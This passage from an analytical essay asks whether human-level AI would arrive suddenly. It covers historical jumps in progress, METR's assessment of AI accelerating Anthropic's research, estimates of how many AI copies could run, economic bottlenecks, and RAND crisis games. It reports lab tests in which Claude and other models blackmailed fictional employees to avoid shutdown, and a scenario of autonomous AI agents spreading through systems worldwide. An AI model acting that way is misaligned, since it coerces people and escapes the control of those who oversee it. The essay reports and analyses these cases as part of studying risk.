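The formula subtracts the 5 because five years of progress would have happened anyway. AI Impacts counted anything over 10 years as a jump and anything over 100 as a large one, so this example falls just short of a large jump. The researchers also judged by eye whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend, and called those that did "robust". A jump in a noisy trend might be 200 years by the formula and still not be very surprising.

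They found 63 events that caused jumps of at least ten years, but only ten that caused large and robust ones. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists these:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the SS Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
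- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier materials

This gives two quite different base rates. Each trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, or 0.1% a year, which would give a chance of about 2% over two decades. But these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The 14% seems more relevant to human-level AI. If we assume that AI will reach human level at some point, the chance that it will do so in a jump depends on what share of progress comes in jumps, not on how many years contain one.

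Both numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The post *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found "big" jumps in 12. Its author guessed that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust jumps. That would be 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends, and the author thought even 8% might be too high.

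The study also included two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognizing images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. An earlier AI Impacts analysis, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, called the default chance of a large jump "quite low" and found the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, though "not decisively so". Grace later wrote that large jumps had turned out to be more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

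AI Impacts' method measures jumps in years of past progress, which makes them look small in a fast-moving field like AI. Greenblatt estimated that two years of AI progress is equivalent to multiplying effective computing power by about 400. An overnight leap of that size could overturn a government's plans, but the method wouldn't count it as a jump. The study shows that jumps worth a century of past progress are rare, but it is much less reassuring about smaller ones that could still be disastrous.

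Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When one did so in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. People tracking airplanes could have foreseen this jump, which would have astonished anyone tracking only the speed of ships. Similarly, an AI that improves steadily but lacks one skill essential to a job could cause a sudden jump when it acquires that skill. If Byrnes is right, people who plot the progress of language models are tracking the wrong technology and could be surprised in the same way.

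### Twice as fast is not a jump

In November 2026, METR published evidence that AI progress had sped up at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

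The estimate depends mainly on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. So the speed-up is probably real, but "twice" is a rough middle value. The speed-up may also not extend to work without clear right answers, where Epoch's tests found AI weakest.

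Doubling the speed of progress makes the curve steeper without putting a step in it. If progress continues at s times the old rate for t years, then:

lead over the old trend = (s − 1) × t years

If AI progress doubled in speed, AI would be one year ahead of the old trend after one year and ten years ahead after ten. Ten years is the smallest lead that AI Impacts would count as a jump, but this one wouldn't count because it would have built up gradually. The printing press is a good precedent. In AI Impacts' data, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 soon after printing began, but the jump then was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

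Faster progress can turn into something like a jump if it feeds on itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simple example with invented numbers shows why compounding matters so much. Suppose that AI research now runs at twice its old speed, and that its speed doubles again each time AI advances by what used to take two years:

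| Speed compared with the old rate | Progress made, in years at the old rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 12 months |
| 4 times | 2 | 6 months |
| 8 times | 2 | 3 months |
| 16 times | 2 | 6 weeks |

Eight years' worth of progress takes less than two years. The progress in each row takes half as long as in the row above, so if the pattern continued, all later progress would fit into the following six weeks. Something would obviously stop the pattern before then, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that can't be sped up. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though that is a much weaker claim than saying that none exists.

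Even in this example, progress is continuous. A researcher who saw the results every day would see a curve getting steeper, while a member of the public who tried a new model every six months would eventually see something that looked like a brain in a box. Whether this progress counts as sudden depends partly on how often people can observe it.

### What outsiders get to see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also illustrates how a gradual change could surprise the public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to avoid a race, but the removal means outsiders can't check the conclusion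 they are given.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

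The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measure of capability, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the public found out roughly four months late.

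A four-month delay is short at the current pace but matters more if progress keeps accelerating. In the invented example above, more progress happens in the last four months before the two-year mark than in the previous twenty. How much warning people get affects which preparations are worth making, and a company's disclosure habits could shorten that warning as much as a technical breakthrough would.

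METR could at least examine Anthropic, because people knew which company to ask and the company agreed. In Byrnes's scenario, the developers might be a few researchers with ten chips and a method that hardly anyone took seriously, so their success could surprise the world even if they had published every result.

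## How much would change in the first months?

Besides being easy to copy, a human-level AI would have several advantages over one more capable person. It could run faster on better hardware and work through nights and weekends. It could also pass on what it learned, because a developer that improves one copy of a model can update the others the same day, whereas a hospital has to train each radiologist separately.

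*We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, imagines a chief executive whose competitor launches a product at 2:00 a.m. Her customers' AI representatives call at 2:01 to hear her response, and her own AI staff have a list of options ready before she wakes up. The AI has done hours of work overnight, but the company still has to wait for her to wake up. How much changes in the first months depends on how much work the machines can do and how much of that work then has to wait for something else.

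### How many copies could run

To estimate the number of copies, suppose that a company runs its new model on the same computers that trained it. A model with N parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, needs about 2N arithmetic operations to produce one token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computers also have to work out how to adjust each parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the training run lasts T seconds:

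computing speed = 6ND ÷ T operations per second

output when running the model = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T tokens per second

The model's size doesn't affect how many tokens the training computers could produce per second, because a larger model takes proportionally more computing power both to train and to run. If training took 100 days and used 30 trillion tokens, those computers could produce about 10 million tokens a second.

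The next step is to decide how many tokens a second count as one worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. Rounding up to 10 gives about one million workers. But an AI may need far more than 10 tokens to do what a person does in a second. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or about 28 to 280 for every second of human work. At 100 tokens a second per worker, the same computers could run only about 100,000 workers.

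*Counting AGIs* reviews several such estimates, including one for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Using this method, he estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies, each producing 10 tokens a second.

The formula overstates what the hardware can do, because it assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. Epoch AI assumed that chips running GPT-5 achieve only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. Long documents reduce efficiency further, because the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from one fairly efficient model, depending on how much text each request contained. At 100 tokens a second per worker, that is 5 million to 200 million workers.

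In other ways, the formula gives too low a number. Companies set aside roughly as much computing power for running models as for training them, so a company that stopped training could run about twice as many copies. It could also rent more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A company whose AI could earn a professional's salary could afford to outbid many other users, though its rivals would be bidding too. *Counting AGIs* notes that a government might restrict access on security grounds. Software can also work all 168 hours of the week, so a million copies could supply as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40-hour weeks.

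### Why the estimates differ so much

Karnofsky's figure is several hundred million. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year with the computing power it had used for training. He compared this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

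His total is about a thousand times the amount of work in the one-million estimate. Nearly all of the difference comes from how much more computing power he assumed it takes to train a model than to run it. At 10 tokens a second, his numbers would correspond to a model trained on about 33 quadrillion tokens, instead of 30 trillion. He took the computing figures from a report on how much computing power transformative AI might need, and he imagined an AI arriving around 2036. If AI arrived sooner, with training runs like today's, there would be far fewer copies at first.

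Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's actual hardware that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Dividing this by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks through in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for the software tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods to get an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

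A year later, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, based on projected shipments of the memory those chips need. They found that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one.

| Estimate | Hardware | Workers |
|---|---|---|
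| 3D ÷ T, at 100 tokens a second each | One training cluster | 100,000 |
| 3D ÷ T, at 10 tokens a second each | One training cluster | 1 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | 7 million |
| Cold Takes | The cluster that trains human-level AI around 2036 | Several hundred million, for a year |
| Li and Bye | All chips from 2025 through 2027, best models | Equivalent to 140–700 million full-time workers |
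| Li and Bye | The same chips, cheaper model | Equivalent to 8 billion full-time workers |

These figures show how many hours of work the hardware could supply if the AI were able to do the work, not how many people AI could replace today. The 8 billion figure is an especially poor guide to the effects of human-level AI, because it is based on a cheaper model, and the first human-level AI may well be expensive to run.

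A million copies would add little to the economy's workforce. The United States had about 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so even working nonstop, the copies would add only about 3% to the hours those people work. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in all, and not all of them are researchers. If the company that built the AI used every copy for research, it would have a hundred times as many workers as all those companies combined. The first months could therefore change that company enormously while most people noticed little.

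The number of copies would also grow. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. If that continued, a company with a fixed budget could run about 3.6 times as many equally capable copies after six months. This estimate is rough because the measurements come from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

Developers can also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed. But the fast copies could finish a year-long chain of reasoning in about a week, which no number of human-speed copies could do.

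### The slowest steps

Most jobs include something that thinking faster doesn't help with, such as waiting for cement to set or for a court to sit. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit it. A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how severe the limit can be. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

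overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If AI does 80% of the work, the whole job can never go more than five times as fast, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before. Speeding up AI's share a hundredfold instead of tenfold helps much less than getting AI to do some of that 20%.

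Suppose, for example, that a new drug takes ten years, two for laboratory research and eight for trials and official review. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast, the drug still takes just over eight years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion from real approval times. Any drug that completes its clinical trials and wins approval by 2030 is already in development, so AI's own discoveries are unlikely to reach patients by then under current rules.

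The formula assumes that people keep doing the work in the same way, but they often wouldn't. AI that chose better drug candidates would reduce the number of failed trials, even if each trial took as long as before. Companies could run many more trials at once. Governments might shorten the review if they had a thousand promising drugs waiting. Epoch AI points out that if more discoveries were held up, people would have stronger incentives and more resources to get past the bottlenecks. These changes would take time to arrange, so the formula is probably a better guide to the first six months than to the first ten years.

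A million workers also may not do their share of the work a million times as fast as one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next one. Similarly, in AI research, one experiment often has to finish before anyone can design the next.

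Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A million copies of a model could waste most of their effort on the same promising idea, though Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Copies would also need no time to get to know the project or each other, since a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

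Whether research then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing up the work. If these methods improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual models of an intelligence explosion still apply. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, research settles at a higher but steady rate of growth. Nobody knows which of these would happen. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Ramez Naam, a futurist, also argues against expecting dramatic gains from large groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026).

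### Weak links and wages

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones of Stanford University calls the tasks that hold back the others "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant that hires a hundred extra cooks but has only one waiter won't serve many more meals, so the elasticity between cooking and serving is low.

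In a standard model, suppose that tasks making up a share s of the economy become infinitely productive, while the supply of everything else stays fixed. If σ is the elasticity and is below 1, total output rises by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, this equals 1 ÷ (1 − s), the upper limit in Amdahl's law. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with this elasticity, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones uses this result to show how strong the effect of weak links can be.

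The answer depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. If AI could do 80% of the economy's work at no cost, output would rise 2.2 times with an elasticity of one third, 5 times with one half and 25 times with two thirds. At an elasticity of 1 or more, the weak links would no longer limit how far output could rise. Economists can estimate elasticities from past data, but nobody has data from an economy in which machines do 80% of the tasks that people do now.

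In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, model how automation affects growth. They find that it speeds growth up, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. This is strong evidence against assuming that rapid progress in some tasks must quickly transform the whole economy. But they calibrated the model to the history of automation, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI that could do everything arrived next year. That scenario would start with far fewer weak links.

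Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh considered that case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They ranked tasks by complexity and supposed that machines master the simpler ones first. Each time machines take over a task, its workers move to tasks that machines can't yet do. More people then compete for the remaining work, which lowers wages. But the economy also accumulates more machines and buildings, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages.

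If automation is slow enough, the second effect is stronger and wages can rise forever. Wages collapse if machines can eventually do every task, and they can start to fall well before that if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh considered full automation within 20 years and within five, and the five-year scenario leaves much less time for investment to catch up. The model therefore gives a reason to care about sudden arrival even if the economy would end up in the same place either way.

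In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumed that computers could do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He divided work into "bottleneck" tasks, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, and "supplementary" ones, which it doesn't. In his model, as computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck tasks, while people may keep some of the supplementary ones. Each worker's pay approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and workers' share of income falls toward zero.

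This generalizes Hanson's falling-wage argument. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while an engineer would earn $50 to $100. If AI could do all of the engineer's work at that price, then by Restrepo's reasoning the engineer's pay would move toward the lower figure. A shortage of chips could delay this. Total income would also be growing, so workers could receive a smaller share of it without becoming poorer.

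Restrepo's results describe the distant future, and the other two models cover years or decades. None of them includes the details that matter most in the first few months, such as notice periods, annual budgets and the time it takes to approve a new supplier.

### Would adoption take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think these details matter for much longer than a few months. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products into use. AI methods can improve quickly while diffusion stays slow, because people, organizations and laws have to change first. They expect the full economic effects to take decades.

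Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an even slower pace where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users need evidence that a system is reliable and regulators require it.

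*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that the arrival of AGI would be unlike the first nuclear explosion, which was an obvious event with immediate military consequences. According to the paper, no particular level of capability would suddenly change the economy, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing specific to do. The confusion over the threshold in September 2026 fits this prediction well.

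One objection is that human-level AI, unlike an electric motor, could help a firm reorganize around it. The AI could write the software that connects it to the firm's records, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. In the simplest case, the firm might not have to reorganize at all. It could give the AI an email account and a list of tasks, as it would a new remote employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that this could make the economic effects arrive suddenly, because firms would put off adapting to weaker AI until a better one came along that required little change.

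New firms could also use AI without having to persuade established ones to adopt it. A start-up with five people and a thousand AI accountants could compete directly for an established accounting firm's customers. The start-up would still need licenses, insurance and clients who trusted it, all of which have to come from others. AI might prepare a license application in an hour, but the licensing board would still meet on its normal schedule unless it had automated its own work too.

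So the objection seems right about obstacles that consist of work, and much weaker about those that need someone's permission or time to pass. Adoption could be quick in programming, research and online services, and slow in hospitals, courts and construction. The companies that build AI would be among the first to adopt it, because they know it well, control their own software and need few people's approval. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief - October 8, 2026*, reported that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising fast.

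There also has to be enough demand for the agents' work. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the chips they counted served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So either demand will grow faster than it has so far, or prices will fall, or many of the agents will go unused. A commenter on the article thought falling prices were the most natural outcome because they have already been falling so fast.

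### What had happened by late 2026

People were adopting AI quickly. Stewart reported that near-daily use had more than doubled. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, published in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. AI was spreading much faster than electricity, which took decades, although it had the advantage of reaching people through computers and phones they already owned.

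But people who use AI don't necessarily use it for everything it can do. In April 2026, Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* described an OpenAI study of workers whose jobs are most vulnerable to automation, such as bookkeepers and data-entry keyers. These workers used AI for three times as many of the tasks it could help with as people in safer jobs did, but still for only a fraction of what it could theoretically do. Alex Martin-Richmond, a labor economist at OpenAI, told IT Brief UK that many people were still working out how to use the tools fully, and called this a "capability overhang".

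Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap. It might also be smaller than it looks, because a task that AI can do in theory may take so much checking that a sensible bookkeeper does it herself. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in promoting the idea that its products can do more than customers realize, and in reassuring workers. Its report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact", which is sound advice but consistent with almost any result.

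The United States had no mass unemployment by late 2026, even though AI could help prove famous theorems. This counts against the prediction that impressive abilities would destroy jobs within months. It is weaker evidence against the thought experiment, because the AI of 2026 could not yet do whole jobs. In Hong's November tests for Epoch, no model met the standard for an employee on any task. Firms that keep their analysts may be slow to adopt AI, or may have tried it and found they still need analysts. Only the first explanation supports the claim that human-level AI would spread slowly.

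A better test is to look at jobs where AI already does most of the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found effects there. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers had held steady or grown. Other changes in those industries could explain part of the fall, though the researchers tried to allow for shocks that affected whole firms.

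The pattern makes sense if employers find it easier not to hire a beginner than to dismiss someone experienced. It suggests that unemployment might be one of the last measures to reflect the effects of human-level AI. A firm can cancel a job advertisement or let a contractor's agreement expire within a week, and neither would count as a layoff.

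## What would governments do on the day after?

Governments would have to act long before unemployment figures could guide them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has fifty million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and a national security advisor has to tell a head of state what to worry about.

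The geniuses are copies of an AI model in a data center, and they think ten times as fast as people. In the two weeks a committee needs to agree on a recommendation, the copies can do the equivalent of 20 weeks of human thinking. At 100 times human speed, the top of the range in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, they could do almost four years' worth.

### Five risks and their premises

Amodei thought a competent official would probably call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". He listed five risks, but each needs something more than the sudden appearance of 50 million geniuses:

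| Risk | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The AI acts against people on its own | Many copies share a harmful aim and pursue it together |
| Somebody uses it for mass destruction | It obeys, and dangerous people can get access to it |
| Somebody uses it to seize power | It obeys, and one leader, company or state controls most of it |
| It disrupts the economy | It is cheap to run, and firms can put it to work quickly |
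| Rapid change destabilizes society in other ways | New technology spreads faster than people can adjust |

Measures against mass destruction can make a seizure of power more likely. If anyone can rent human-level AI, terrorists can too, but if a government restricts access to stop them, whoever still has access gains power over everyone else. An advisor who treated the five risks as one threat could easily recommend a measure that reduced one risk and increased another.

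The first risk depends on the AIs' motives. Fifty million very able people would normally disagree with one another, and the well-meaning ones could help to stop the rest. Amodei answers that AI companies use similar training methods and that most copies may come from a handful of models, so nearly all of them could share the same fault. He also reports that in laboratory tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who had the power to shut it down, and that models from the other major developers often did the same. This is good evidence that copies could share a fault, but it doesn't show that they would work together towards a common aim. Amodei rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, because he thinks people who hold it mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof.

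Economic disruption requires neither a hostile AI nor a malicious user, so it takes the fewest assumptions beyond the arrival of human-level AI. It still depends on the AI's price and on how fast firms can reorganize, neither of which can be inferred from how intelligent the AI is.

Some critics doubted that such a country was close. A short review, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, identifies five properties the geniuses need and treats three as significant obstacles: being smarter than top humans in most fields, acting alone over long periods, and coordinating many copies. Coordination matters most to the advisor, because without it 50 million copies might still take people's jobs but would find it much harder to take over a country.

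Quartz pointed to Amodei's commercial position, describing his warning as delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". His position is a fair reason for caution where he relies on what he has seen inside his own company, as he partly does when he says that powerful AI could be one or two years away. It doesn't count against the parts of his argument that readers can check for themselves.

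Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei's essay was worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. The legal remedy for autonomous AI is mild. Amodei wants to start with laws that make AI companies disclose how they test their models and what goes wrong, and to add stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger appears. This is consistent with the talk of the worst threat in a century, because the advisor knows that the geniuses have arrived, while a real legislator has to impose costs on companies for a danger that may never arise. So the thought experiment gives little direct support to the laws. Amodei argues for disclosure on the grounds that nobody yet knows how serious the danger is, and the thought experiment removes much of that uncertainty.

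In the supposition, the country also stays the same size while the advisor thinks. If AI kept getting cheaper at the rate Epoch AI found, the same budget could run about 180 million geniuses after six months. An advisor who expected this growth might conclude that the best time to act was when there were only a few thousand geniuses.

### How RAND stages the crisis

RAND has turned the advisor's problem into a series of crisis games, also called tabletop exercises. The method, "The Day After", predates the worry about AGI. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before adapting it to attacks on information systems, as its report *Strategic Information Warfare* explains.

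*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI version. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on what has happened, and the players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players advise again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

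A game takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. Each game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are now. This makes each game a small nearcast, with the same weakness as Karnofsky's Magma scenario.

Note-takers record which judgments the advice depended on, which capabilities the players wished they had, and which "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wanted. RAND collects these because the effects of AGI could be very large but are hard to predict in detail. Smith and colleagues therefore think the US government will probably deal with them by reacting to one incident after another, more than by making policy in advance, but it can still prepare for the incidents.

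Girven, who writes about the games for RAND, counted 52 runs in about a year, across nine scenarios with names such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. The runs took more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario closest to the original thought experiment. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports what the players did.

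In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. The players have to judge whether this is technically possible and decide how to respond. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says that its system has passed a performance threshold that represents AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players then have to judge the company's technical claim, knowing that it wants their support.

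Players spent much of the discussion on what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed about what would happen if China built AGI first. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage more seriously considered measures that would help American AI but might make a military crisis with China more likely. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

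Predd and colleagues found that the advice also depended on how much time players thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues mention two common definitions: an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, and an AI that can rapidly become superhuman. A player using the first definition might expect a new supply of office workers, which would take years to transform an economy or an army, leaving time to consult allies and go through Congress. A player using the second might expect the leading country to be far ahead within months. Players who saw a first-mover advantage did favor aggressive responses that would require bypassing normal government procedures.

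The designers could have reduced this disagreement by telling players exactly what the company's system could do, but the vagueness turned out to be realistic. An official responding to Brockman's and Huang's announcements in September 2026 would have been in much the same position as the players.

Pairing the two events probably also influenced the advice. Players heard about a Chinese program with a 12-month deadline before hearing from the American company, so they had reason to think of the company as an asset in a race. If they had first heard about a dangerous failure at the company, they might have been slower to offer it classified data. Because all six runs used the same scenario, they can't show how much the order mattered.

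### An attack, a pandemic and an economic crisis

In Robot Insurgency, a game that RAND ran four times in 2025, a large cyberattack has disrupted vehicles, robots and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents are acting on their own and spreading through computer systems around the world, with no known motive.

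Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and that the responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to stop it from spreading. A government that acted on a wrong guess in the first week might be unable to switch to the right response in the second.

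Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure better. They also wanted a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, communications they could trust, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis. Many doubted that the government could analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, because most of the people who know how work for private companies. They never agreed on what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

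In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally, whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. Since this would also help against a natural pandemic, the case for it doesn't depend on the scenario being likely.

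The largest set of results is about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) combines 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers, and the report concludes that the disruption could "outpace every tool the government currently has". This is a useful warning about the tools, but it is not independent evidence about the speed of job losses, because the players were responding to an economic crisis that the designers had put into the scenario.

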